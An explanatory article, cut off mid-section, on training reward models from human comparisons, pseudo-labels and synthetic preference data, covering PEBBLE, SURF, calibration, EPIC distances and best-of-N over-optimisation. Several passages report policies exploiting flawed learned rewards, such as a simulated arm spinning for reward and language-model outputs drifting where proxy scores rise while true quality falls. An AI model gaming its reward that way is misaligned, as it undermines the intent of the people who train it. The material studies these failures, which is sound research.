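# Pseudo-labels and synthetic preference data for training reward models

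## How a reward is learned from comparisons, and where artificial labels enter

Reinforcement learning trains an agent, such as a simulated robot or a language model, by trial and error. The agent acts, receives a numerical score called the reward, and shifts towards behaviour that scores higher. In a board game, the rules determine the reward. For a robot that should scramble an egg, or a chatbot that should give helpful answers, nobody knows how to write a formula for the reward, so researchers train a second model, the *reward model*, to supply it. The reward model learns from comparisons in which a person picks the better of two pieces of behaviour. Training adjusts the model until preferred behaviour scores higher.

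A reward model may need thousands of comparisons, and each one takes a person time to make. Pseudo-labels and synthetic preference data supplement a small set of human comparisons. A *pseudo-label* is a model's verdict on a pair that no person has judged, used as a training target. A *synthetic pair* contains at least one piece of behaviour constructed for training, whether a person or a model labels the pair.

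### From a comparison to a reward

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, gave the method its modern form. They showed people pairs of one- to two-second clips of a simulated robot or an Atari game and asked which was better. They chose comparisons over scores mainly because people found it much easier to give consistent comparisons. On the robot tasks, comparisons also worked better than exact scores supplied by a program, probably because the size of the rewards varied so much that a model had trouble predicting them. On Atari, neither was consistently better. Comparing clips also takes less skill than giving a demonstration, since someone who could never steer a many-jointed robot through a backflip can still recognise one. Most later work stays close to this framework, according to *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two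 Acts* (2026).

A *segment* is a short run of consecutive states and actions. For a language model, the equivalent is a response to a prompt. The *teacher* is the person or program that compares two segments. The teacher's label y is 1 if it prefers segment A, 0 if it prefers B, and 0.5 if they tie. Pairs the teacher cannot compare are excluded from the data. Some papers write the same labels differently; *PrefO2O* (2026), for example, writes a tie as −1.

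The reward model assigns a reward to each step, and the sum over a segment is its total reward, R. The *Bradley–Terry model*, a statistical rule from 1952, turns two totals into a probability that the teacher prefers A:

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{R_A}}{e^{R_A}+e^{R_B}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(R_A-R_B)}}$$

Only the difference between the totals counts. Chess ratings work on the same principle, with the gap between two players' points giving the chance that one beats the other. Training then minimises the *cross-entropy loss*, which is small when the model gave a high probability to the label and large when it gave a low one:

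$$L = -\,y\,\log P(A \succ B)\;-\;(1-y)\,\log P(B \succ A)$$

Suppose the model gives segment A a total of 3.0 and segment B a total of 1.0. The difference of 2.0 gives a predicted probability of about 0.88 that the teacher prefers A. If the label favours A, the loss is 0.13 and training widens the gap a little. If the label favours B, the loss is 2.13 and training pushes the gap the other way, about seven times as hard. If the label is a tie, the loss is 1.13 and training draws the two totals together. So when the model already ranks a pair correctly, a wrong label changes the model much more than a right one would. Christiano and colleagues reduced this effect by assuming a 10% chance that the person had answered at random, which keeps the loss on any pair below about 3.

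### The training loop, and why it runs short of labels

Fitting the reward model is one step in a cycle. The *policy*, the rule by which the agent picks its actions, produces behaviour. The system draws pairs of segments from this behaviour, sends them to the teacher, and fits the reward model to all the labels collected so far. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm then uses the new rewards to improve the policy, and the cycle repeats. To choose pairs worth labelling, Christiano and colleagues trained an *ensemble*, several reward models on the same task, and picked the pairs on which the models' predictions differed most. They called this a crude approximation, and on some tasks it did worse than choosing at random.

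The teacher has to keep supplying labels throughout training because the reward model needs labels on the agent's current behavior. When all the labels were gathered at the start, the reward model captured only part of the task, and the policy learned odd ways to earn reward. In the video game Pong, for example, it sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, which led to endless identical volleys.

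Contractors in the 2017 experiments took an average of three to five seconds per query. The robot tasks needed 700 human labels and the Atari games 5,500. Five thousand labels took roughly five hours of work, which would cost $36 at the US minimum wage, compared with $25 for the computing.

Text takes longer to judge than a two-second clip. For *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), which trained reward models for language models, each annotation took between ten seconds and five minutes and cost an estimated $0.10 to $0.70, and the team completed 2,000 to 3,000 a week. In *Human or Synthetic?*, Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026) calculated a cost of $1.30 to $1.55 per human-labelled pair by dividing what crowdworkers were paid for an earlier dataset by its size. A pair for which models wrote the conversation and chose the winner cost them one to two cents. The ratio of human to synthetic cost is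 about 130 to 1 on their figures for helpful dialogue, but only about 5 to 1 if the cheapest *Skywork-Reward-V2* annotation is compared with their more expensive synthetic pair.

### PEBBLE and its buffer

One answer is to get more out of each human label, as *PEBBLE* (Lee, Smith and Abbeel, 2021) does. Many later methods build on it. The 2017 system learned only from what the current policy had just done and then discarded the experience. PEBBLE stores every state and action in a *replay buffer* and trains on them repeatedly. Because the stored rewards come from older and worse reward models, PEBBLE rescores the entire buffer each time the reward model changes. It also has the agent explore before the first query, with a bonus for reaching states unlike those it has already visited. Without this exploration, the teacher would be comparing clips of an untrained agent twitching and would have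 little basis for preferring one.

After 1,400 queries on three simulated walking and running tasks, PEBBLE matched the same learning algorithm given the true reward. The researchers also made comparisons themselves, and used 50 to teach a one-legged robot to do a backflip. Learning a reward can help when a hand-written one is flawed. In another trial, a two-legged walker trained on the benchmark's hand-written reward got the maximum score while using only one leg. With 200 human comparisons, it learned to walk on both.

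Researchers still build on PEBBLE. *PRIMT* (2025) used it as the base for every method in its comparison. Other researchers have kept the loop and changed one part. *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (2026) lists several of these changes, including a filter for noisy labels and a method that moves two predicted rewards closer together when the teacher reports a tie.

The buffer is the important part for pseudo-labelling. Any stretch of stored behaviour can serve as a segment, and any two segments make a pair. Ten thousand segments make nearly 50 million pairs, of which a teacher may label a thousand or so. The rest are *unlabelled pairs*, which take no extra work to collect because the agent had to produce the behaviour anyway in order to learn. *SURF* (Park, Seo and colleagues, 2022) added one step to PEBBLE: the reward model labels pairs from the buffer, and only the labels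 it predicts with high confidence are kept. Although unlabelled pairs don't show what anybody wants, Kang, He and colleagues (2023) note in *STRAPPER* that they carry information about which segments occur and how they are distributed.

### Where pseudo-labels come from

The technique is older than preference learning and was developed in image classification. *Self-training*, in which a model learns from labels that it or an earlier version of it produced, goes back decades, and *DoubleMatch* (2022) dates research on mixing labelled and unlabelled data to the 1960s. Dong-Hyun Lee (2013), in *Pseudo-Label*, introduced a very simple version for neural networks, which treats the class the network considers most probable as the true label and recomputes it at every update. He raised the weight of these labels slowly from zero to limit the harm from the network's early guesses. With 600 labelled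 handwritten digits, the error rate fell from 8.57% to 5.03%. Sohn, Berthelot and colleagues (2020), in *FixMatch*, added a confidence threshold and *consistency regularisation*, which trains a model to give the same answer for an example and an altered copy of it. Their network labels a lightly shifted or mirrored photograph, discards the label unless its probability reaches 0.95, and then learns to give the same label to a heavily distorted copy. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, this reached 94.93% accuracy with 250 labels and 88.61% with 40. Plain pseudo-labelling with 250 labels got about half the photographs wrong, so the gain came from combining pseudo-labels with the threshold and consistency regularisation.

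Pseudo-labelling extends easily from photographs to preferences, because a comparison is a classification problem with two classes, "A is better" and "B is better". Kang and colleagues describe the procedure as a cycle. A first reward model learns from the human labels and labels the unlabelled pairs. A second model learns from both sets and then replaces the first as the labeller.

In the earlier example, the reward model gives A a total of 3.0 and B a total of 1.0, so it ranks A higher. If training uses that ranking as a definite label, the loss is 0.13 and the gap widens, whether or not a person would have preferred A. A label that a reward model makes for itself strengthens the ranking it already has, and can never produce the large correction that a contrary human label would. Correction has to come from the human labels on other pairs, or from a labeller whose labels can differ from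 the ranking of the model in training.

### Three things called "synthetic"

Papers in this field use "synthetic" to mean at least three things, and a reader who confuses them will misread the results.

In some papers the behaviour is real and only the label is artificial. *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* (2026) took 155,577 pairs of chatbot responses that people had compared, replaced each human label with a language model's, and called the result a synthetic preference dataset, though the responses were unchanged. The new labels matched the human ones in 68% of cases. In robotics, *Beyond Pairwise Feedback* (2026) uses a vision-language model to label scenes from a simulated arm's own attempts, inside the usual loop. *Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a pretrained video model to extend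 a handful of labels to unlabelled pairs.

In other work, the behaviour being compared is artificial. *Limited Preference Data?* (2025) constructs new pairs among a language model's internal numerical representations without generating any text for them. Park and colleagues cut shorter clips from the segments in a labelled pair and keep the original preference label. People can also label artificial behaviour. In *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models*, Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues (2026) trained a simulator on recordings of a car-racing game. A person then drove for a few minutes in the simulator, where a crash harms nothing, and compared segments of the driving.

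With language models, the line between pseudo-labelled and synthetic data is less clear because a model writes the response either way, so it helps to ask why the response was written. The chatbot responses that a judge relabelled came from ordinary use. Banerjee and colleagues had one model invent conversations from randomly drawn personas, solely for training, and another model judge them, so "synthetic" in their paper refers to both the conversations and the labels.

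The third use of the word is in experiments, where a *scripted teacher*, a program with access to the true reward of a benchmark task, answers the comparisons in place of a person. Christiano and colleagues called theirs a synthetic oracle, and *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (2023) uses the term synthetic labeler. In the basic form, the teacher's answers are always correct by construction, which makes them nearly the opposite of pseudo-labels.

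| Who makes the segments | Who makes the label | Result | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| The policy in training | A person | Labelled pair | Christiano and colleagues |
| The policy in training | A scripted teacher | Labelled pair, in an experiment | Lee and colleagues, PEBBLE |
| The policy in training | The reward model | Pair with a pseudo-label | Park and colleagues |
| Chatbots in ordinary use | A judge model | Pair with a pseudo-label | *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* |
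| A person driving in a learned simulator | A person | Synthetic pair, human label | Kazantzidis and colleagues |
| A program that crops labelled segments | Nobody anew: the old label carries over | Synthetic pair, inherited label | Park and colleagues |
| A generator model | A judge model | Synthetic pair with a pseudo-label | Banerjee and colleagues |

Researchers use scripted teachers because they answer instantly, and because a known reward lets them measure exactly how well the trained agent does. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021) point out in *B-Pref* that testing every candidate algorithm on real people would take far too long. They also thought a perfect teacher unrealistic, so they wrote one with adjustable faults. It skips a pair of clips if both clips' total true rewards are below one threshold, and declares a tie if the totals differ by less than a second threshold. Otherwise it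 picks a clip at random with Bradley–Terry probabilities, which can give more weight to the end of a clip, and then flips the answer with a set probability. At one of their settings, the teacher would pick the worse of two clips with true totals of 3.0 and 1.0 about 12% of the time.

PEBBLE and the 2017 method both did fairly well with teachers that made no errors, but often did badly with this noisy teacher or with one that flipped 10% of its answers. On a hard four-legged walking task, teachers that declared ties or skipped pairs were more useful than one that always named a winner. Errors are the concern for pseudo-labels, because any model that labels pairs will get some wrong.

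People also differ from scripted teachers in ways that randomly flipping labels does not imitate. In the 2017 experiments, human labels on Atari often did only as well as 40% fewer scripted labels. On one robot task, however, human labels did clearly better, apparently because the instructions told people to prefer a robot that stood upright. *Residual Reward Models* (2025) had five volunteers compare segments while seeing the true reward totals. It describes a kind of pair where a scripted teacher would have chosen the segment with the higher total, but most volunteers chose the other because the higher-scoring movement looked clumsy.

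## How wrong labels and wrong rewards are measured

Wrong pseudo-labels do harm by changing the reward model, which then changes what the policy learns. Researchers can check the labels, the reward model's predictions, the rewards, or the trained policy's behaviour. The earlier checks take little effort but often predict the behaviour poorly. The later ones take more effort, and most need a true reward for comparison, which rarely exists outside an experiment.

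### Counting wrong labels

*Coverage* is the share of unlabelled pairs that a method accepts for training. *Label accuracy* is the share of the accepted labels that are right:

$$\text{coverage}=\frac{\text{accepted pairs}}{\text{unlabelled pairs}}\qquad\quad \text{label accuracy}=\frac{\text{correct accepted labels}}{\text{accepted pairs}}$$

Researchers can measure coverage by counting the pairs that received pseudo-labels. To measure accuracy, they also need correct labels for comparison, so they either have a scripted teacher label the same pairs and keep those labels out of training, or set aside some human labels.

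Suppose a reward model labels 1,000 unlabelled pairs and gets 80% right. Accepting them all puts 200 wrong labels into training. If a confidence threshold accepts only 400 of the pairs, at 95% accuracy, the number of wrong labels falls to 20, but the number of right labels also falls, from 800 to 380. The 600 rejected pairs had 420 right labels and 180 wrong ones, which is 70% accuracy and much better than guessing.

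The smaller set can train a worse model if it holds only easy pairs. Under the Bradley–Terry loss, a label pushes the two totals apart with a strength of 1 − p, where p is the probability the model already gave to that label. At p = 0.97 the push is 0.03, and at p = 0.60 it is 0.40, about thirteen times as strong. When the model in training is also the labeller, a high threshold therefore selects the pairs that change it least. These tend to be easy comparisons, such as a robot walking against a robot lying on the floor. A model can rank all of these correctly and learn nothing about which of two walks is better, which is the comparison that matters once the policy can walk. Training also makes the model more confident in the 20 wrong labels.

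Even a low error rate can do harm, but the error rate alone doesn't show how much. Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, compared a scripted teacher that never erred with one that chose by Bradley–Terry probabilities, so that its mistakes fell mostly on close pairs. Fewer than 3% of the second teacher's labels were wrong where they counted them, but the resulting policies were much worse, and adding more of the same data seemed to hurt. Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, also added errors that fell mainly on similar segments, and found that a moderate amount sometimes improved the trained agent even though the reward model fitted worse. They suspect the errors kept the model from putting too much weight on differences between near-identical segments. The benefit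 appeared mostly with corrections, where the teacher supplies a better version of a segment, so the two results don't directly contradict each other.

### Calibration

A confidence threshold is only as good as the probabilities it acts on. A reward model is *calibrated* if it is right on about 80% of the pairs to which it gives 80% confidence, and likewise at every other level. The usual test sorts N pairs into bins by confidence and averages the gap between the accuracy and the mean confidence in each bin:

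$$\text{calibration error}=\sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\text{accuracy}_b-\text{confidence}_b\bigr|$$

Accuracy alone can't reveal a calibration problem. Doubling every reward leaves each pair's ranking, and therefore the accuracy, unchanged. But a gap of 2.0 between two total rewards becomes 4.0, which raises the predicted probability from 0.88 to 0.98. The pair then passes a threshold of 0.95 even though the model has learned nothing new.

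All-or-nothing labels encourage this problem because they don't record how close the decision was. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, trained reward models on such labels, then rescaled the models' outputs to fit graded probabilities. They could do this because their labels came from another model, which could also supply the probabilities. When each pair has only one human verdict, researchers have to pool many pairs to estimate such probabilities.

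Merk, Geles and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Acrobatic Flight from Preferences*, made the probability depend on how far an ensemble of reward models disagrees. They divide the gap between the mean totals, μ, by the combined spread of the predictions, σ:

$$P(A \succ B)=\Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_A-\mu_B}{\sqrt{\sigma_A^2+\sigma_B^2}}\right)$$

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With mean totals of 3.0 and 1.0 and a spread of 1 on each, the probability is 0.92. If the spread on each is 2, it drops to 0.76. The members of an ensemble can drift towards identical predictions, which would push the probabilities towards 0 or 1, so Merk and colleagues added a penalty that holds the average spread near a target they chose. The confidence therefore depends partly on that target.

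A well-calibrated model can still be useless. If the first option wins in half the pairs, a model that always gives it a 50% chance of winning is perfectly calibrated but can't rank anything. Calibration can also fail when the policy starts producing behaviour unlike that in the test pairs.

### Accuracy on held-out comparisons

The standard way to check a reward model is to keep some labelled pairs out of training and count how often the model gives the preferred segment the higher total reward. Random guessing scores 50%. A high score shows that the model generalises beyond its training pairs, but only to pairs like those in the test.

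Tien and colleagues showed how little that can guarantee. They took a policy trained on the true reward, made it act at random between 0% and 100% of the time, and recorded 324 runs of varying quality. They compared every run with every other to get 52,326 labelled pairs for training, and used 1,770 pairs from 60 separate runs for testing. They trained a reward model on the training pairs, then used it to train a new policy. The tasks were to bring the tip of a simulated arm to a target, feed a person with a spoon, and scratch an itch on a person's arm.

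| Task | Accuracy on held-out pairs | Success rate, policy trained on the learned reward | Success rate, policy trained on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Itch scratching | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

The reaching arm folded up and spun. In the training runs, high speed was slightly correlated with high reward, and the reward model learned this correlation. No training run contained an arm spinning as fast as the policy eventually spun it, so no labelled pair could correct the error. In the feeding task, the spoon nearly always approached from the front, and the model learned to reward a smaller signed distance to the mouth. This distance is negative once the spoon has passed the mouth, so the policy received more reward by moving the spoon behind the person's head.

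More data didn't reliably improve the policy. On the reaching task, increasing the training pairs from 780 to 52,326 raised held-out accuracy from 93.9% to 96.6%, but the policy's true return fell from −13.3 to −42.7. When the labels contained errors, a model with 99.5% validation accuracy led to worse behaviour than a model with 98.5% that was trained on less data. Removing inputs that didn't affect the true reward, such as joint speeds, greatly improved the reaching policy but raised accuracy only slightly.

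Held-out accuracy also gives every mistake the same weight. Misranking two responses that the policy would never produce does no harm, and *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) argues that some wrong rankings even help training. The paper tests versions of accuracy that weight each mistake by its likely harm. These versions usually correlate with a language model's later performance better than plain accuracy does, though sometimes still weakly.

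### Correlation with a known reward

If the true reward is known, as on a benchmark task, researchers can compare it with the learned one directly. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023) point out in *STARC* that subtracting one from the other doesn't work. Multiplying a reward by a thousand greatly changes its values without changing how it ranks policies. If a reward's values are all close to zero, reversing its sign barely changes them but makes the best policy the worst.

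Correlation avoids both problems because it doesn't depend on the scale of the rewards but does change when their sign flips. Metz and colleagues computed it for reward models trained on six kinds of simulated feedback, including comparisons and ratings, and found no strong relation between the correlation and the agents' performance. On a four-legged walking task (Ant), the learned rewards correlated highly with the true reward, but the agent was still mediocre. On a humanoid task, the correlation was low, but the agents came close to expert performance, particularly with rewards learned from demonstrations.

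One reason is that two rewards can look different at every step and still favour the same behaviour. *Potential shaping* assigns each state s a height Φ(s), pays the agent for climbing and charges it for descending:

$$R'(s,a,s')=R(s,a,s')+\gamma\,\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$$

The agent moves from state s to state s′ by taking action a, and γ, a number just below 1, discounts later rewards. Over a long run, the amounts added to and subtracted from the reward cancel except for a term that depends on the starting state. Since the agent can't change where it starts, the best policy stays the same even though the reward at each step can change completely.

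Correlating the total rewards of whole runs removes most of this effect, but only if every run starts in the same place. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) reports a distance of 0.56, on a scale from 0 to 1, between two equivalent rewards on a toy task with varying starts.

### EPIC and other distances between rewards

Gleave and colleagues designed EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison) to remove potential shaping first and correlate afterwards. The first step converts each reward to a standard form:

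$$C(R)(s,a,s')=R(s,a,s')+\mathbb{E}\bigl[\gamma R(s',A,S')-R(s,A,S')-\gamma R(S,A,S')\bigr]$$

Capital letters stand for states and actions drawn at random, and 𝔼 for the average over the draws. If shaping adds to the height of s′, the first term in the brackets falls by the same amount, and the second does the same job for s. The third removes any constant. The second step takes the correlation ρ between the two standardised rewards over a collection of steps and turns it into a distance:

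$$D_{\text{EPIC}}=\sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{2}}$$

The distance between two reward functions is 0 if they are equivalent, about 0.71 if they are unrelated, and 1 if they are opposites. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) explains that the distance is a pseudometric because two functions with different values can still be at distance zero.

EPIC measures the distance between reward functions without training a policy, and in a maze task this distance predicted how well policies would perform. A reward learned from comparisons was 0.07 from the true reward, and a policy trained on it earned −5.6, close to the −5.2 earned by a policy trained on the true reward. Two rewards inferred from demonstrations were 0.57 and 0.78 away, and policies trained on them earned −27 and −31. Under certain conditions, a small distance also provably limits how much return is lost.

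The measured distance between two rewards depends heavily on which steps are used to compare them. Gleave and colleagues built a reward called Mirage, which is identical to the true one except that a spot behind a wall gives more reward than the goal. The distance between Mirage and the true reward was less than 0.0001 on an expert's steps, 0.017 on random steps, and 0.40 on a mixture of the two, because only the mixture reached the spot often enough. A policy trained on Mirage got a return of −30.

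Tien and colleagues found the same problem in rewards that nobody had designed to mislead. On the feeding task, they measured the distance from the true reward to two learned rewards, one trained on noisy labels and one on clean labels. On the runs used to train the reward models, the noisy-label reward was closer, at 0.136 against 0.165. On the states the policies later visited, it was farther away, at 0.164 against 0.130, so anyone who checked only the training runs would have chosen the wrong model.

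EPIC's random draws also combine states that could never follow one another. A learned reward's values for these impossible steps are inaccurate, according to *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022), which instead draws the next states from the environment's own rules. Skalse and colleagues also cancelled differences between rewards that average out over the possible results of an action. They compared 49,152 pairs of rewards in small random environments and correlated each distance with *regret*, the return lost by optimising the wrong reward. The correlation was 0.78 for EPIC and for the 2022 method, and 0.86 for theirs. On a simulated robot arm, sampling noise inflated their estimates so much that a reward and its own shaped copy came out 0.90 apart instead of 0, but the estimates still ranked the rewards correctly.

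These distances require a true reward, which human preference data doesn't include. Gleave and colleagues suggest training a stand-in on a large set of human data and measuring other models against it. Language-model researchers do something similar when they score responses with a stronger model.

### Best-of-N and the gold reward model

*Best-of-N* selection is a quick way to see the effects of optimising against a reward model. The policy writes N responses to a prompt, the reward model picks the one it scores highest, and a judge scores that response. The policy needs no further training. Human judges would be best, but Gao and colleagues considered them too expensive for the many measurements needed to fit a curve. Instead, they used a *gold reward model* with 6 billion parameters and treated its scores as the truth. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, and they used 90% of these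 to train smaller reward models, which they call proxies, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters.

They measured the amount of optimisation by how far the selected responses drift from the policy's usual output, as a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For best-of-N it follows from N alone:

$$\text{KL}=\log N-\frac{N-1}{N}$$

That makes 0.64 for N = 4, 5.9 for N = 1,000 and 10 for N = 60,000. As N grew, the proxy's score kept climbing. The gold score rose at first, levelled off and then fell. This is *over-optimisation*: beyond some point, pushing harder on the learned reward makes the true result worse. With d for the square root of the KL divergence, two simple curves fitted the gold scores, one for best-of-N and one for reinforcement learning:

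$$R_{\text{best-of-N}}=d\,(\alpha-\beta d)\qquad\quad R_{\text{RL}}=d\,(\alpha-\beta\log d)$$

The constant α describes the early gain and β describes how quickly it diminishes. Both depend on the method and the proxy. The best-of-N curve peaks at d = α/2β. The gain falls to zero at twice that value of d, where the KL divergence is four times as large. Gao and colleagues chose this curve using data up to N = 1,000, and it then predicted their results up to N = 60,000.

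Random error in the proxy can't explain the fall in the gold score. If the proxy's errors are independent of the gold score and vary as much as it does, a response that is 2 points above average on the proxy should be 1 point above average on the gold model. The gold score would still rise with the proxy score, but only half as fast. For it to fall, optimisation must be leading to responses on which the proxy is systematically wrong, much as the reaching policy learned to spin.

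In the same experiments, proxy reward models of every size did barely better than chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. Going through the same data four times instead of once made no difference, while using four times as many comparisons gave a substantially better result. Pseudo-labels increase the number of comparisons, but the gold model labelled the extra pairs here, so the experiment doesn't measure how much of the gain would remain if the proxy had labelled them itself.

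Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, repeated the design with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. Their formula includes both the amount of preference data and the amount of optimisation, and it explains 97% to 99% of the variation in their results.

A gold model can share flaws with the proxy. If both overrate long answers, for example, longer answers raise both scores, and the result looks like an improvement even if the answers are no better.

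### The return of the trained policy

The most direct test is to train a policy on the learned reward and then score its behaviour with the true one. Its *return* is the expected sum of true rewards over a run:

$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}\Bigl[\sum_t \gamma^t\,r(s_t,a_t)\Bigr]$$

Papers often report the return of a policy trained on a learned reward as a percentage of the return the same algorithm gets when it trains on the true reward. Merk and colleagues taught a simulated drone to fly continuous loops from 1,000 scripted comparisons. Their method reached 88.4% of the true-reward return, compared with 55.2% for a standard method. The true-reward return averaged 432 with a standard deviation of 191 over three runs, so the decimals in these percentages mean little.

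A low return can come from a bad reward model or from a training algorithm that failed to optimise a good one. If an expert policy is available, it is easy to tell which by comparing the learned reward for the expert and the trained policy. In Tien and colleagues' reaching task, the learned reward was 45.0 for the trained, spinning policy and 3.4 for the expert, so the reward model was at fault. On a running task called HalfCheetah, a reward model trained on the largest dataset gave the expert 816 and the trained policy 191, which means the algorithm had failed to optimise the learned reward.

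A high return can also be misleading. Gleave and colleagues give the example of a user who ranks three states A, B, C and a reward model that has learned A, C, B. The agent goes to A, so it looks perfect, but if A is later blocked, it goes to C, the state the user likes least. In their maze, the policies trained jointly with the demonstration-based rewards earned about −5, while new policies trained from scratch on the finished rewards earned about −30. A good return during joint training therefore doesn't prove that the reward model would work for another policy.

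### Whether benchmarks predict results

Training a language model to test each candidate reward model is expensive, so developers mostly choose by benchmark scores. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) has 1,865 prompts, most with one right response and three wrong ones. Random guessing scores 25%, compared with 50% on pairs of responses, and models score about 20 points lower than on the original RewardBench. The best model in the paper's table, from the Skywork-Reward-V2 family, averaged 84.1% and scored 66.3% on following precise instructions. A separate set contains questions like "Name a color of the rainbow", which have several right answers. A good model should score every right answer above every wrong one without strongly favouring one right answer over another.

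The benchmark itself contains pseudo-labels. For the questions on factual accuracy, two language models judged each response. The team used a verdict only when both models agreed, and did spot checks by hand.

Malik and colleagues found that RewardBench 2 scores correlate strongly with best-of-N results. The scores predict reinforcement learning results less well, because those also depend on which model the reward model was trained from. Performance can drop sharply if that model is from a different family than the policy, so the top-ranked reward model may be a poor choice.

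Other papers also report gaps between a reward model's benchmark score and the performance of the policy trained with it. *R-Align* (2026) trained the same 8-billion-parameter policy with each of two judge models that had comparable scores on three benchmarks, including RewardBench 2. The reward rose steadily in both runs, but with one of the judges the policy's actual performance collapsed. In *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), a higher score on the original RewardBench didn't necessarily lead to a better chatbot. The reward model's weak spots mattered more. With a 7-billion-parameter reward model, the policy learned to write longer answers, while with a 72-billion-parameter one, the length stayed much more stable.

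*Personalized RewardBench* (2026) tests whether reward models can match individual users' tastes. Its ranking of reward models had a correlation with their ranking in use of 0.26 for best-of-N and 0.37 for reinforcement learning, where 1 is perfect agreement. The correlations for two other benchmarks were between 0.03 and 0.14. These figures appear to come from ranking only six models, and if so, even 0.37 could easily be due to chance.

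A benchmark score is good enough to rule out poor reward models and reasonably good for choosing one for best-of-N sampling. It is not enough on its own to choose between two strong candidates for reinforcement learning.

### What a scripted teacher cannot show

Most of the robot results above depend on a hand-written reward function. If that function doesn't capture what people care about, the scripted labels and the policy's score won't either.

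Merk and colleagues measured this gap for their drone. Their hand-written reward adds points for speed along a circle and subtracts penalties for leaving the plane of the loop and for jerky commands. A person watched 1,064 pairs of simulated clips and gave 1,000 usable answers, of which 76 were ties. In 561 of the other 924 pairs, or 60.7%, the reward was higher for the clip the person preferred, compared with about half expected from guessing. The same person had designed the reward, so unfamiliarity with the task can't explain the mismatch. Merk and colleagues think observers judge a manoeuvre as a whole, by its smoothness and timing, which is hard to express as a sum of rewards for single moments.

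The 60.7% isn't a general measure of how badly formulas match people. The study used one annotator and left measuring agreement between independent annotators for later, so some of the mismatch may come from that person's inconsistency. The selection also favoured pairs on which the reward models disagreed, which are probably harder than average.

In this study, a pseudo-labeller that copied the scripted teacher perfectly would have 100% label accuracy by the usual measure but 60.7% by the designer's judgement. The 88.4% return has the same limitation, because it measures how well the drone satisfied the formula.

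The human annotator saw the drone's path from one viewpoint and couldn't see how fast it was rotating or how much energy it used, which a program can read directly. Without a true reward, no return could be computed for the policy trained on human labels, so the annotator chose its final version by eye. That version flew the loops on a real 220-gram drone, as did the three policies trained on the hand-written reward or on scripted labels, including the one that had reached only 55.2% in simulation.

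## Confidence thresholds and time-cropping, tested on simulated robots

SURF extends PEBBLE by pseudo-labeling pairs from the replay buffer on which the reward model is nearly certain, and by cutting shorter clips from every pair so that each label can be used for many slightly different examples. When Park and colleagues tested it in 2022 with a scripted teacher that made no mistakes, SURF did much better than PEBBLE. Two later papers found that it did worse than PEBBLE or other closely related methods. It is also unclear from the training objective why the pseudo-labels would help, because the reward model has the least left to learn from pairs on which it is already nearly certain.

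### How SURF trains the reward model

SURF keeps most of PEBBLE, including the ensemble of three reward models. The agent pauses at regular intervals for a feedback session. The system draws ten times as many pairs as the teacher will compare, then gives the teacher the tenth on which the reward models disagree most. It also draws unlabelled pairs at random from the buffer, ten for every labelled pair if the run's total budget is at least 1,000 labels and a hundred if the budget is smaller. A run with 100 labels therefore has 10,000 unlabelled pairs to train on.

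The reward model then goes through many small updates, each with five steps:

1. Draw a batch of labelled pairs and four times as many unlabelled pairs.
2. Crop the labelled pairs and keep the teacher's labels.
3. Predict which segment of each unlabelled pair is better, and use the prediction as its pseudo-label.
4. Crop the unlabelled pairs.
5. Compute the loss on both sets, ignore every unlabelled pair whose confidence doesn't exceed the threshold, and adjust the reward model.

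The model makes new pseudo-labels at every update, so it may later drop a pair it accepts now or reverse its label. The model always picks a winner when it pseudo-labels a pair, although a teacher can declare a tie.

With ℓ for the cross-entropy loss on one pair, y for the teacher's label and ŷ for the pseudo-label, the objective is:

$$L=\underset{\text{labelled}}{\mathbb{E}}\bigl[\ell(A,B,y)\bigr]+\lambda\,\underset{\text{unlabelled}}{\mathbb{E}}\bigl[\ell(A,B,\hat y)\cdot\mathbf{1}(c>\tau)\bigr]$$

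Here c is the model's confidence, the probability it gives to the segment it ranks higher. The term **1**(c > τ) is 1 when the confidence exceeds the threshold τ and 0 otherwise. The loss weight λ sets how much the pseudo-labels count. Park and colleagues set λ to 1 whenever the reward model took the robot's joint positions and similar measurements as input. They set τ to 0.999 for two robot-arm tasks and a running task, and to 0.99 for the rest.

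SURF asks a human or scripted teacher to label pairs on which its reward models disagree, and it assigns pseudo-labels to pairs on which the model is confident. This makes the threshold hard to check, because researchers would need correct labels for the confident pairs to find out whether 99% confidence means 99% accuracy, and SURF never asks the teacher about those pairs.

### Cropping in time

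Park and colleagues assumed that a person who prefers one clip of a robot to another would probably still prefer it if both clips started a moment later or ran slightly longer, just as a photograph of a cat still shows a cat after someone trims its edges.

The teacher compares two segments of 50 steps. According to *PbRL*, a set of Chinese-language blog notes on the SURF paper and its peer review, the system stores each segment with five extra steps on either side, 60 in total. For each update, it picks a random length between 45 and 55 steps and cuts a clip of that length from each stored segment. The starting points are independent, so one clip can begin up to 15 steps earlier in its segment than the other. The clips have to be the same length because the model adds up rewards over the steps, and a longer clip could get a higher total simply by having more steps.

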